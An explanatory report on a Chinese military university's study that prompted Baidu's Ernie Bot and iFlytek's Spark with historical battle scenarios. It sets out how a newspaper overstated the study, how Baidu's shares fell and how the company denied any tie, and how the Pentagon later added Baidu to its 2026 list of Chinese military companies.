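# The Chinese military university study that used Baidu's Ernie Bot

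## What was reported in January 2024, and who was involved?

In December 2023, four researchers at the Information Engineering University, a school of the Chinese military, published a paper about using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to predict how a battle will develop. They gave battle scenarios to two Chinese chatbots, Ernie Bot from the search company Baidu and Spark from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. On Friday 12 January 2024, the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post reported in *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its own AI system to the two chatbots. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong the following Monday, and the company denied any partnership with the university.

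### The university and its parent force

The Information Engineering University is in Zhengzhou, in central China, and is strong in cryptography, network security and mathematics. In January 2024 it belonged to the Strategic Support Force, a branch of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA created the branch in the reforms that began in late 2015 and gave it most of the military's space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare capabilities, according to *China's Strategic Support Force*, a study from the press of the US National Defense University. Weiss and Green (2025), in *The PLA Goes Back to School*, describe the university as the PLA's central hub for cyber talent over roughly a decade, with the Strategic Support Force taking its graduates. This explains why the news agencies treated the paper as more than campus research. *Tech firm Baidu denies report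 that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked*, AP's wire story of 15 January, describes the authors' employer as a university affiliated with the PLA's cyberwarfare division.

The PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024, three months after the newspaper's article, and replaced it with three smaller arms: the Cyberspace Force, the Information Support Force and the Aerospace Force. Costello (2025) explains in *The Cyberspace Force* that all three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the highest body in the Chinese armed forces. The university kept its name, its campus and most of its size, but it lost two subjects in a reorganisation in May 2025. Foreign languages moved to the National University of Defense Technology, and battlefield information assurance (roughly, keeping military data and communications dependable in the field) moved to a new university in Wuhan,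 which trains officers for the Information Support Force. According to Weiss and Green, Zhengzhou's graduates now go mainly to the Cyberspace Force.

### The companies and their chatbots

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in answer to a written request, called a prompt. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the worldwide interest in these systems to their human-like responses to questions in ordinary language. A user types a prompt into a web page or an app, and can then ask a further question or paste the model's reply into the next prompt. Some models, called multimodal, also accept images or sound, so a prompt can consist of a picture and a question about it. The researchers used Spark in this way, with a map. The company behind the chatbot does not need to know who the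 user is or what the answers are for.

Baidu, which operates China's leading search engine, was early among Chinese companies in offering a rival to ChatGPT. It released Ernie Bot in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Baidu opened the chatbot to the general public in August 2023 and by December was reporting more than 100 million users, according to AP. The researchers' paper came out that month. The Ernie model involved is now old, and Baidu unveiled its successor, Ernie 5.0, in November 2025 (ForkLog, *Baidu and Alibaba Accelerate AI Innovations*, 2025).

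iFlytek introduced Spark, which it also markets as SparkDesk, at an event in the city of Hefei in May 2023, where its chairman Liu Qingfeng presented the model; China Services Info's *SparkDesk puts iFlytek in bot race* covered the launch. The company came into the story with a different standing in Washington. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that in effect bars companies from doing business with American firms. The department's stated ground was that iFlytek and the others it listed were "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in the Xinjiang region, as TechNode (2019) reported at the time. So one of the two chatbot makers had lived under American restrictions for more than four years when the article appeared.

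A Chinese policy known as military-civil fusion lies behind the interest in both companies. According to a September 2025 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, the government encourages the PLA and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian companies and universities, in the hope that civilian technology will speed up the modernisation of the armed forces. Beijing openly wants such technology to reach the military, so investors had little reason to think a report that Baidu's had reached it was far-fetched.

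### What the newspaper claimed

The article began with an AI system that the PLA already had. It described Chinese scientists using technology like ChatGPT to teach an "experimental military artificial intelligence" more about unpredictable human enemies. The sentence that later caused the trouble was in the second paragraph, which said that a research laboratory of the Strategic Support Force had "forged a physical link between its AI system and" Ernie and Spark. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a hostile newsletter piece, reproduces the original sentence beside the amended version.

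According to the newspaper, the military AI converted large amounts of sensor data and reports from frontline units into written descriptions or images, which it passed to the commercial models. Once the models had replied that they understood, the military AI automatically generated further prompts on tasks such as combat simulation. The newspaper reported that the whole process was "completely free of human involvement".

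The newspaper named Sun Yifeng as the project's scientist and gave two examples of his team's work. In one, a simulation of a 2011 American invasion of Libya, the military AI gave the commercial models details of both armies' weapons and positions. After several exchanges, the models correctly forecast the American forces' next move. In the other, the military AI drew a detailed map and gave it to Spark, and the images improved the results enough for the analyses to meet the requirements of practical use. The newspaper also reported that Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague, outlining an attack without the details a commander needs.

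The newspaper reported that Sun and his colleagues wanted to make military AI more "humanlike". It said that a cunning opponent can deceive a machine, and that commercial models, which are trained on novels, news reports and historical documents, might help a military system better understand how people behave. Sun's team also wrote that people overestimate or underestimate threats on the battlefield because they hold on to fixed beliefs, and that machine assistance could compensate for this.

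The South China Morning Post reported that this was the first time the Chinese military had publicly confirmed using commercial LLMs. Later in the article, it noted that military facilities do not usually connect directly to civilian networks, for security reasons. Sun's team had given no details of the link between the two systems and had stressed that the work was preliminary. An unnamed computer scientist in Beijing mentioned the *Terminator* films and warned against giving such models unrestricted access to military networks.

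The South China Morning Post belongs to Alibaba, a competitor of Baidu in AI, as the newspaper's *Alibaba* topic page states and MediaPost's *Baidu AI Linked To China's PLA* noted at the time.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On the Friday of publication, Baidu's American shares fell 7% on the Nasdaq to close at $109.11, Xu (2024) reported in *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Baidu first commented on Saturday, saying that it had no affiliation with the university and no knowledge of the project. Its Hong Kong shares still fell 11.5% on Monday 15 January, closing at HK$100.50 in their worst session since late 2022. The Hang Seng index, which tracks the largest companies on the Hong Kong exchange, ended that day flat (*Baidu sinks 11.5%, refutes report linking Ernie AI to Chinese military*, 2024), so a general slump does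 not explain the loss.

Pekingnology reported that Baidu lost HK$36 billion of market value, and the share price supports that figure. The shares fell 11.5% to close at HK$100.50, down about HK$13 from about HK$113.60 before the weekend. Baidu's annual report lists about 2.8 billion shares at the end of 2023, which puts the total loss at a little over HK$36 billion.

The 7% fall in New York and the 11.5% fall in Hong Kong overlap. Each American share represents eight ordinary ones, according to Baidu's stock exchange announcement, *Response to Media Reports* (2024). Friday's Nasdaq close was therefore worth about HK$106 per ordinary share, already some 6% below the last Hong Kong price. More than half of Monday's fall in Hong Kong reflected the earlier drop in New York, and the rest, around 5%, was new. US markets were closed that day for the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday, as Goldstein (2024)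 mentioned in *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling*, so American investors could not react.

Meanwhile the newspaper had changed its article. It had originally reported that the laboratory had "forged a physical link between" its system and the chatbots, but the new version said the laboratory "has tested its AI system on" them. The newspaper did not explain the change at first, according to OODA Loop's *Baidu Sinks Most Since 2022 Despite Denying Links to PLA AI* (2024), which reproduces a Bloomberg story. According to Pekingnology, a notice of the change appeared only at 6:04 pm on Monday, after the day's trading had ended. The exact time of the change is unclear, but it was probably during Monday's session or earlier. Daily Maverick's *Baidu denies report of military ties after shares plummet* already has the milder wording, and it seems to date from before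 the close because it gives the fall as "as much as 10%".

The paper also became harder to access that Monday. According to OODA Loop's fuller account, readers in Hong Kong and Taiwan got an error page when they followed the link, while readers in mainland China could still open it. Early accounts said only that the paper had been taken offline. The coverage did not establish who restricted access or why.

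That evening Baidu issued its stock exchange announcement, denying any business collaboration with the authors and adding that the newspaper had "clarified and corrected" its report. Bloomberg's *Baidu Recoups Some Losses After Denying Report on PLA AI Links* (2024) reported that the shares rose by as much as 4.3% on Tuesday, recovering at most a third of Monday's loss, before giving up some of the gain.

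### Why the wording mattered

Anyone could use Ernie Bot, so officers at a military university could have typed questions into it without Baidu knowing. A physical link between a military laboratory's computers and a company's model, however, suggests that people at both ends were involved. Pekingnology said the original sentence would therefore imply that Baidu and iFlytek had knowingly cooperated with the PLA researchers.

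Investors thought Washington might punish companies that knowingly cooperated with the PLA. AP described a fear that the US could sanction Chinese technology firms with military or government links, as it had sanctioned Huawei, the telecommunications company that American officials regard as an espionage risk. Daily Maverick quoted Steven Leung, a director at the brokerage UOB Kay Hian, as saying that with sentiment towards China so weak, "investors sell first no matter if the news is true or not".

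How much those two words contributed to the fall is less certain than the newspaper's critics suggested. Alicia Yap, an analyst at the bank Citi, thought the market had probably overreacted, but not necessarily to the claim of a physical link. According to TipRanks' *Baidu selloff on SCMP article likely overreaction, says Citi*, she thought investors saw a risk in "any association or cooperation with Chinese military entities", and a PLA university's paper about battlefields that involved Ernie was enough to raise that concern. The timing also suggests that the wording was not the only cause. If the milder sentence was online while the shares were still falling, it did not stop the selling, and neither the correction nor Baidu's announcement fully restored the price. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée thought this logical, telling Bloomberg that "the doubt has already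 been cast in investors minds". The original wording very likely made the selling worse by presenting a customer nobody at Baidu had heard of as a partner, but the association with the PLA did harm without it. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu and the newspaper's owner, Alibaba, to its list of Chinese military companies, as Asia Times reported.

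## What did the researchers do with the chatbots, and was it described correctly?

The researchers asked Ernie Bot two questions about an American air raid on Libya, gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War with one question about it, and printed the answers. The paper contains no other trials. Most of it describes a military AI system that the authors hoped to build. The South China Morning Post wrote about this system as if it already existed.

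### The paper and its text

*Research on situation awareness agent based on large models*, by Sun Yifeng, Liao Shufan, Wu Jiang and Li Fulin, starts from a problem at many headquarters, where staff receive more information about the battlefield than they can take in and have difficulty seeing where events are heading. The paper went online in December 2023 and came out in print in April 2024, as the first seven pages of volume 46, number 2, of *Command Control & Simulation*. The journal belongs to a research institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned company that builds warships and civilian vessels.

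The full text is hard to obtain outside China. Papers like this one are in CNKI, a subscription database that requires Chinese search terms, according to Pekingnology's 2025 article *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*. The newsletter's original piece on the Baidu story is therefore the most useful source in English. It quotes long passages of the December version in Chinese, with a translation, including the prompts and the answers, some of which the researchers had shortened. The abstract of the printed version is almost word for word the December one. Neither abstract mentions the trials, so comparing them doesn't show whether the printed version kept the trials.

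Pekingnology's editor, Zichen Wang, worked for the state news agency Xinhua for more than 11 years and then joined the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank that CSIS's *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals* describes as non-governmental. His colleague there, Yuxuan Jia, wrote the part of the piece that criticises the paper itself. People in their position may have reasons to play down a story about a Chinese company and the Chinese military. But they printed the Chinese text, so anyone who reads Chinese can check their translation, which is wrong in a few places.

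### The proposed agent

Sun and colleagues proposed an AI agent, a program that plans and takes steps towards a goal itself rather than only replying, as a plain chatbot does. The agent would play through simulated battles and learn how a given state of the battlefield tends to develop. It would then suggest several ways a real battle might go, and humans would make the final decision.

The design has four parts: memory, planning, execution and evaluation. The memory holds what the agent knows about how battles develop, and the researchers wanted an LLM to store this knowledge. They compared the model to a database that users search with prompts instead of keywords. The memory also has a short-term part, which holds incoming information about the battlefield and the current prompt.

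The planning part writes prompts that describe the goal and the current position in ordinary language. The model replies with a step-by-step plan, which the execution part carries out. The evaluation part checks whether plans are workable. Before a battle, it would also test the agent's planning and execution in a virtual environment, a process the authors called "mental calculation". After a real battle, data from the fighting would correct the agent's memory. Jia objected that the authors made no practical suggestions for doing any of this.

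The authors gave examples of existing agents, including AutoGPT, a program that writes its own follow-up prompts. Baidu told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the paper also mentions OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Baidu strongly denies rumor of link between its AI tool*, 2024). Those mentions probably come from the authors' table of existing agents, because the trials used only Ernie Bot and Spark. The authors also discussed "large sequence models", which would learn from records of battlefield states instead of text, but did not test one and wrote that the training needed further study.

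The researchers left most of this design out of the trials. They used a commercial chatbot in place of the long-term memory and reduced planning to a single rule, that the chatbot's answer became the opponent's next move. The exchanges they published involve no simulated battle, no learning and no evaluation component. At most, these exchanges could show whether a general-purpose model contains enough information about war to be useful as such an agent's memory.

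### Ernie Bot plans a strike on Libya

In the first trial, the researchers took Libya's side and tried to predict what the American forces would do. Their prompt listed the forces of both countries, including Libyan anti-aircraft missile brigades to the east and west of Tripoli and 24 American F-111F bombers. It also listed the main targets, including Muammar Gaddafi's command post and his residence in the Aziziyah barracks. They told Ernie Bot to assume an attack in two phases, first on Libya's air defences and then on the main targets, and asked for a plan and the route of the reconnaissance flights in the first phase.

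Ernie Bot replied with a list of aircraft. Half of the F-111Fs and half of the EF-111A jamming planes would fly reconnaissance, with support from radar planes and tankers. Half of the F-111Fs and half of the A-6E attack aircraft would strike the missile launchers, with support from fighters and jamming planes from the aircraft carriers America and Coral Sea. The quoted answer gives no reconnaissance route.

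The researchers concluded that Ernie Bot could predict which tasks the enemy would assign to each type of aircraft. But they found its answer too general because it did not specify what individual aircraft would do, and they attributed this to the breadth of the model's knowledge. Jia thought a more detailed prompt might have produced a more detailed answer.

The forces and targets match those of a real operation, El Dorado Canyon. On the night of 14 to 15 April 1986, American aircraft from Britain and from the same two carriers bombed Tripoli and Benghazi. The US government launched the raid after a bomb killed American soldiers at a West Berlin discotheque. Readers can check Ernie Bot's plan against histories of the raid, such as *1986*, a short official account by the Air Force Historical Support Division.

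The American attack did begin with the air defences, but the researchers had already told Ernie Bot that. It still had to work out which aircraft would do what, and it did this poorly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, jamming planes and naval aircraft with radar-seeking missiles began suppressing the Libyan defences at 1:50 am, and the first bombs hit the main targets at exactly 2:00. The F-111Fs had no role in suppressing the defences. All 18 that flew on to Libya had targets in Tripoli, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* (1999).

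Ernie Bot also got several details wrong. It provided two tankers for refuelling, but 29 Air Force tankers took off from England. It put two pilots in each F-111F, but the crew lost in the raid was a pilot and a weapon systems officer, according to USAFE-AFAFRICA's *Historical highlight*. It also placed F/A-18 fighters on both carriers, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, only the Coral Sea had them. That last mistake may have come from the researchers, since the paper omits part of the prompt's list of American forces.

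### Ernie Bot proposes Libya's response

The researchers then asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the American plan. Ernie Bot suggested concentrating missile brigades around likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi, firing anti-ship missiles at the carriers, jamming the American aircraft, using ground troops against a possible landing, and working with other countries such as Russia. It added that these measures were hypothetical.

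This answer disappointed the researchers. They wrote that the model could predict to some extent, but that its predictions did not amount to situation awareness. A useful system would follow a battle through several phases, with several possible branches, so that a commander could prepare for each of them, but Ernie Bot's suggestions were too general for that.

The researchers' verdict was fair, if anything a little kind. The prompt had already put missile brigades around Tripoli, so the first suggestion was roughly what Libya was already doing. The American plan was an air raid with no landing. In 1986 Libya would have had to turn to the Soviet Union, not Russia, which suggests that Ernie Bot had not identified the year of the scenario.

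### Spark reads a map of the Gulf War

The researchers hoped a picture would help, so they gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War. They asked it to summarise the next moves of six coalition formations, including the American XVIII Airborne Corps, VII Corps and I Marine Expeditionary Force. Spark answered that the XVIII Airborne Corps and the joint Arab forces would advance towards Basra, in southern Iraq, and that the other four would head for Hafar al-Batin.

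The researchers preferred this answer. They wrote that maps made the predictions more specific, and quoted the part about Basra as an example. Their evaluation does not mention Hafar al-Batin, which is in Saudi Arabia, more than 70 km from the Iraqi border and more than 90 km from Kuwait. The coalition was attacking northwards out of Saudi Arabia, so Spark's answer had four of the six formations moving away from the enemy and into their own rear.

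*One Hundred Hours*, a chapter of a US Army history of the war, describes where the troops went. VII Corps was to drive north into Iraq and then turn east to attack the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The marines headed straight for Kuwait City. Basra is a reasonable answer for the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose task was to block the Euphrates valley and then attack east, but not for the Arab forces, which advanced into Kuwait.

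The mistake is more striking because the map had arrows, which normally show where the units went on a map of a past battle. Spark therefore had to read the map more than it had to predict. It may have picked up a place name from the map without following the arrows, but the researchers did not look into this.

### How much the trials could show

Better answers would not have proved much either. Both battles are famous, and as Jia pointed out, accounts of them were very likely in the models' training data. A model could therefore have answered correctly from memory without being able to forecast a new battle. Surprisingly, the models still made mistakes that a short history of either campaign would have corrected.

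The authors did not score the answers. They gave no criteria for a good prediction and did not systematically compare the answers with the real events. They also had no baseline, such as an officer's answer to the same question or the result of a simpler computer program. They judged the answers mainly by how specific they were, but an answer can be specific without being a good prediction, as Spark's directions to Hafar al-Batin show.

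The researchers' conclusion about maps has another problem. When they added a picture for the Gulf War question, they also changed the model, the war and the wording they had used for the Libya questions, and any of these changes could have made the answer more specific. To test whether the map helped, they would have had to ask Spark about the same battle with and without it. Nobody else can repeat the Libya trials exactly, because the paper does not give the full prompt.

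### The newspaper's account against the text

The newspaper's most serious mistake was to describe a proposal as a working system. In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues called their work "a preliminary idea and attempt" and left the question of how to build training data for the agent's memory to later research. The newspaper's correction removed the "physical link" but still referred to the laboratory's existing "AI system", so it did not fix this mistake. Pekingnology later found the same mistake in other science stories in the newspaper, such as a 2025 report on a deep-sea cable cutter that its designers had tested only in a water tank.

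Pekingnology overcorrects when it says there was no military AI at all. Sun and Wu had already published research on software agents for wargames, including a 2022 paper on land combat, and they may well have had working programs of that kind. But nothing in the December paper indicates that such a program ever exchanged messages with a chatbot.

The researchers almost certainly wrote the prompts themselves, although the newspaper said the military AI did. The study's wording partly explains the newspaper's account. The researchers introduced the Libya trial by writing that an agent "uses natural language to describe the battlefield situation", which sounds like a program at work. The next sentence, about constructing the prompt, has no grammatical subject in Chinese, and the newsletter's translation adds "we" in brackets. The "we" makes sense because the researchers had cut the planning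 part, which was supposed to write prompts, down to almost nothing, and the printed questions look like ones a person would type. AP's report, which Newsday carried, and Global Times both described the researchers as entering the information themselves.

The claim that the process was free of human involvement goes back to the Chinese word 全自动, "fully automatic". The authors used it to describe their goal, a machine that combines plausible moves by both sides and works out the result of the battle fully automatically. The newspaper understood the word but mistook the goal for a description of what had happened. Pekingnology blames a mistranslation and argues that the word here means "of its own volition", but this is strained, because 全自动 is an ordinary word for machines that run by themselves, such as washing machines.

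The newspaper reported that the military AI had drawn a detailed map for Spark, but the authors wrote that they had converted a map of a "classic battle case" into an image. Pekingnology found two published maps with the same arrows, lines and parachute symbols, so it is very unlikely that an AI system drew the one in the paper. The newspaper also reported that the map had made the results meet the requirements for practical use. In the quoted evaluation, the authors wrote more modestly that the predictions became more specific and that this helped towards situation awareness.

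Ernie Bot produced its strike plan in reply to a single prompt that already contained the targets and the order of attack. The newspaper, however, reported that the models had "successfully predicted" the next American move after several rounds of dialogue. The authors credited Ernie Bot with a general idea of which aircraft would do what, but a comparison with the real raid shows that even this was generous.

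The newspaper also got the date wrong. It described an American invasion of Libya in 2011, and Global Times repeated the year. But the F-111F and both carriers had left American service by the end of the 1990s, and the operation was a single night's air raid, not an invasion. Pekingnology gives the right year but names the wrong operation, Prairie Fire, which was a clash in and around the Gulf of Sidra about three weeks before the raid.

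Jia made another mistake in her critique when she translated the authors' description of their method. She replaced "LLM" with "LSTM", the name of an older type of neural network, which made the authors look more confused than they were. Her main objections, to the incomplete prompts and the lack of any proper evaluation, do not depend on the mistranslated sentence.

The newsletter also overstates its case when it says there was no experiment on the chatbots "and thus no link with PLA". Researchers at a PLA university did use Ernie Bot while working on a system for military commanders. They called the trials experiments, and the trials took place, however weak they were. Pekingnology partly concedes this later, when it comments on the newspaper's statement that the Chinese military had publicly confirmed using commercial models for the first time. The newsletter allows that the statement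 is true if giving a model a prompt and reading the answer counts as use.

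## Did Baidu have ties to the Chinese military?

Baidu very probably took no part in the university's study, beyond running a chatbot that anyone could use. It did have at least one tie to China's defence industry, a joint laboratory for military command technology that it opened in 2018 with an institute of a state-owned defence group. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has also classed Baidu as a "Chinese military company". A company can meet the broad US legal definition of that term without any dealings with the PLA, and the Pentagon did not mention the PLA or the study in its published reasons for listing Baidu.

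### Baidu's two denials

Baidu responded to the newspaper twice, with different wording. On Saturday 13 January 2024, it denied any affiliation and any knowledge of the project, and said that if the researchers had used its model, "it would have been the version publicly available online" (Blair, 2024, *US "will probably sanction" Baidu despite Chinese military AI denials*).

By Monday evening, Baidu had dropped the "if" and said the authors had written prompts and received answers using functions open to any user, Xu reported. It said it had not engaged in "any business collaboration" with the authors or their institutions, or provided them with "any tailored service". A business collaboration would cover a contract or joint project, and a tailored service would cover a version of Ernie Bot adapted to the researchers' needs.

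Both denials are compatible with everything the military researchers wrote about their trials, since neither rules out that they used the public chatbot. Baidu could hardly have denied that use, because the paper includes Ernie Bot's answers.

Most of the evidence supports Baidu. All four authors worked at the university, and none at the company. They typed ordinary questions and complained that the answers were too general, which would be strange if Baidu had tailored the service for them. They used a competitor's model for the map.

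This evidence doesn't prove that nobody at Baidu knew about the project, and outsiders can't easily check whether anyone did. Baidu could have searched its user records for the prompts, but the reports of its statements don't mention a search. A contract, letters between the authors and a Baidu employee, or an account with special access would contradict the denials.

Global Times quoted Liu Dingding, a Beijing technology analyst defending Baidu, as saying that the original news report relied on sources "such as a cooperation document between Baidu and a certain department". Liu called this mere speculation in an academic article and did not identify the document or the department. He was probably garbling the newspaper's claim about a link, because the trials did not require an agreement with anyone.

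Blair's article mentioned iFlytek's Spark, but neither it nor the reports by Xu, TechNode and Global Times included a comment from iFlytek. The researchers seem to have used Spark in the same way as Ernie Bot, so there is no more reason to suspect iFlytek than Baidu of taking part. iFlytek was already on an American trade blacklist and had less to lose from the story.

### The command laboratory of 2018

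Baidu had a link to the defence industry before Ernie Bot existed. At a ceremony in Nanjing in 2018, Baidu vice president Yin Shiming and Mao Yongqing, the head of a defence research institute, unveiled a bronze plaque for a "joint lab for intelligent command and control technology". Mao ran the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group that develops electronics for the PLA. *China's 'Civil-Military Fusion' Has Washington Worried* (2018), an article on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, opens with the ceremony.

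Command and control means directing military operations. Mao praised the deal as military-civil fusion in practice, and Yin, who ran cloud computing at Baidu, said the partners should "advance the application of new-generation AI technologies in the area of defense".

The university researchers later worked on a similar problem, how to help commanders understand a battle. But they worked for a different institution and published more than five years after the ceremony, and the accounts of their paper don't connect it to the laboratory. CETC supplies the PLA but is not part of it, so the laboratory doesn't contradict Baidu's denial that it worked with the researchers or their institutions.

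It is harder to reconcile with the broader denial that TechNode reported, in which Baidu said that it "does not provide any customized services to the military". That statement may still be literally true, because it is in the present tense and CETC is a company. But it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that Baidu had never done defence work. TechNode summarised Baidu's position as having no partnership with any Chinese military organisation, which goes further than the sentence it quoted.

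It is unclear what the laboratory produced or how long it operated. The ceremony shows that Baidu was willing to work on military technology in 2018, but not that it delivered any. A record of the PLA buying something from Baidu would be stronger evidence. Neither the Pentagon's published reasons nor the news reports about Baidu's denials mention such a purchase, though one may have happened.

### From the newspaper story to the Pentagon's list

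Within days of the newspaper's article, Wilson Jones, a defence analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Blair that the American response would "probably be sanctions and a ban on Baidu products" for elected politicians and members of the armed forces. Neither followed quickly. The Pentagon's main list of companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States is the Section 1260H list, which Congress ordered in a defence law for 2021. When the Pentagon updated the list in January 2025, a year after the article, it added Baidu's competitor Tencent but not Baidu.

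The Pentagon had changed its position by the autumn. On 7 October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg wrote to the heads of the armed services committees in Congress that Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker BYD should be on the list. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) made the letter public in late November. Feinberg had sent it about three weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. In November it was not clear whether the Pentagon had formally listed the companies. In a letter of 18 December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) welcomed the reported decision and asked the Pentagon to add more companies, in fields including large AI models.

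On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included Baidu, then withdrew it within minutes for reasons unrelated to Baidu. According to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD*, White House officials feared that dropping two Chinese memory-chip makers from the list would suggest these companies were no longer a threat, just before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. The Pentagon put both chipmakers back and released an otherwise almost identical list on 8 June.

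Baidu was one of 17 parent companies that the Pentagon added, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The others included makers of electric cars, solar panels, robots and routers. Investors reacted much more calmly than they had to the newspaper's article. O'Keeffe reported that Baidu's American shares were down 2.1% that afternoon, compared with 7% on the day of the article in January 2024. Investors had also had since November to prepare for the news.

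### The Pentagon's reasons

The Department of Defense explained its decision on Baidu in two sentences of its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It said that Baidu "is indirectly affiliated with SASAC", the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees China's largest state-owned companies. It also called Baidu a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" on the grounds that it "is affiliated with MIIT", the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates China's internet and telecommunications companies and oversees the agency in charge of the defence industry.

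These reasons follow the law's definition closely. A company qualifies if it belongs to, takes orders from, acts for or is affiliated with the PLA or certain other Chinese state bodies, or if it contributes to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. It must also do ordinary business, such as selling goods or services, and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Pentagon did not need to show that Baidu had worked for the armed forces, because SASAC is among the state bodies that count and an affiliation with MIIT is enough to make a company a military-civil fusion contributor.

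The notice doesn't mention Ernie Bot, the Information Engineering University or the joint laboratory. Baidu's entry doesn't mention the PLA either, although many other companies' entries do. For example, the Pentagon listed Tencent for an indirect affiliation with the PLA and the router maker TP-Link for a direct one. Its reasons for listing Baidu are word for word the same as those for Alibaba and SenseTime, an AI company best known for facial recognition. If the Pentagon had wanted to use the study against Baidu, the obvious way would have been to allege a tie to the PLA.

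The two sentences are only a public summary, so the Pentagon may hold unpublished evidence, which could include the laboratory. According to the same notice, SASAC directly owns and controls CETC, so a joint laboratory with a CETC institute might count as an indirect affiliation with SASAC. But Baidu could have become affiliated in many other ways, such as through a state-owned investor or business partner. The wording is identical for Alibaba and SenseTime, so readers cannot tell from it which affiliation the Pentagon had in mind.

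Some accounts of the listing made stronger claims than the notice did. According to the headline of O'Keeffe's article, the Pentagon accused Baidu of "supporting the Chinese military". Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, wrote that Baidu's contribution consisted of projects with MIIT, but the Pentagon cited only an affiliation and named no projects. The word "affiliated" can describe many kinds of relationship, especially for an internet company that MIIT regulates. O'Keeffe noted that, because of China's military-civil fusion policy, the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States.

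Baidu rejected the listing the next day. In *Baidu Responds to Inclusion on U.S. CMC List*, Baidu (2026) said it was neither a Chinese military company nor a military-civil fusion contributor. A spokesperson called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless", according to Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Baidu has a good case in the everyday sense of the term, since most people would expect a military company to make weapons or belong to an army. Whether it meets the legal definition depends on its links to SASAC and MIIT, which Baidu didn't address in its statement. Its denial about military-civil fusion is also harder to accept because its own partner used that term for their deal at the 2018 ceremony.

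### What the listing changes for Baidu

The listing mainly restricts business with the Pentagon, and Baidu said those limits would not affect it. The listing does not freeze Baidu's assets or stop Americans from buying its shares. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with companies on the list. From 30 June 2027 it will also be unable to buy goods or services that include a listed company's products from other suppliers. WilmerHale pointed to an exception for components, but Kobes and colleagues thought it was still unclear how far the final rules would reach into supply chains.

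Another restriction, in force since 17 January 2026, bars Pentagon contractors from using listed companies' AI products, such as Ernie Bot, in their Pentagon work unless the Pentagon grants a waiver. This is the closest the United States has come to the ban on Baidu products that Jones predicted. It took effect for Baidu almost two and a half years after he spoke, and it covers contractors' work rather than politicians' or soldiers' own phones.

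Baidu could also lose lobbyists in Washington. The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with companies that share lobbyists with a company on the list, so a lobbying firm with both kinds of client has to choose between them. The Pentagon's detailed rules on this took effect on 29 June 2026.

American export controls restrict sales of many goods and technologies to military users in China. The listing doesn't automatically make Baidu such a user, but according to Kobes and colleagues, it is a warning sign that suppliers must investigate before they ship controlled items to the company.

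The greatest danger for Baidu is being added to a separate Treasury list of companies whose shares Americans may not buy or sell. Washington has not taken that step, but a law for 2026 gives the president two years to report to Congress on whether companies on the Section 1260H list also belong on the Treasury list. WilmerHale said a Treasury listing would matter most for Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker NIO, because their shares trade in the United States.

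### The court cases

Baidu said in June that it would use all available options to get off the list. It can sue, or it can ask the Pentagon to reconsider by sending evidence that the reasons for its listing are insufficient or out of date. Quartz (2026) reported in late June that Baidu had signalled possible legal action. Four months later, ChinaTechNews's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) described challenges by Alibaba, two BYD subsidiaries, the drone maker DJI and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, but none by Baidu.

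WuXi AppTec's case shows how weak the evidence behind a short entry can be. In one sentence, the Pentagon had alleged that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the PLA and the defence industry regulator. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explained in a note to clients that the Pentagon had misread a web page. It thought a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi AppTec, but that figure was the share of one investment fund's money invested in the company's stock. The group's stake was about 0.001%. The alleged tie to the PLA rested on a single drug study at a military hospital, in which a WuXi AppTec subsidiary was an outside laboratory for a European company.

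The ruling means that the notice alone is poor evidence for the affiliations it lists, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon made similar mistakes about Baidu. Boasberg also left the Pentagon free to list WuXi AppTec again with accurate reasons. In June, before the ruling, WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had so far successfully defended its use of the law in court. Quartz noted, however, that some companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, had used lawsuits to get off Pentagon blacklists.

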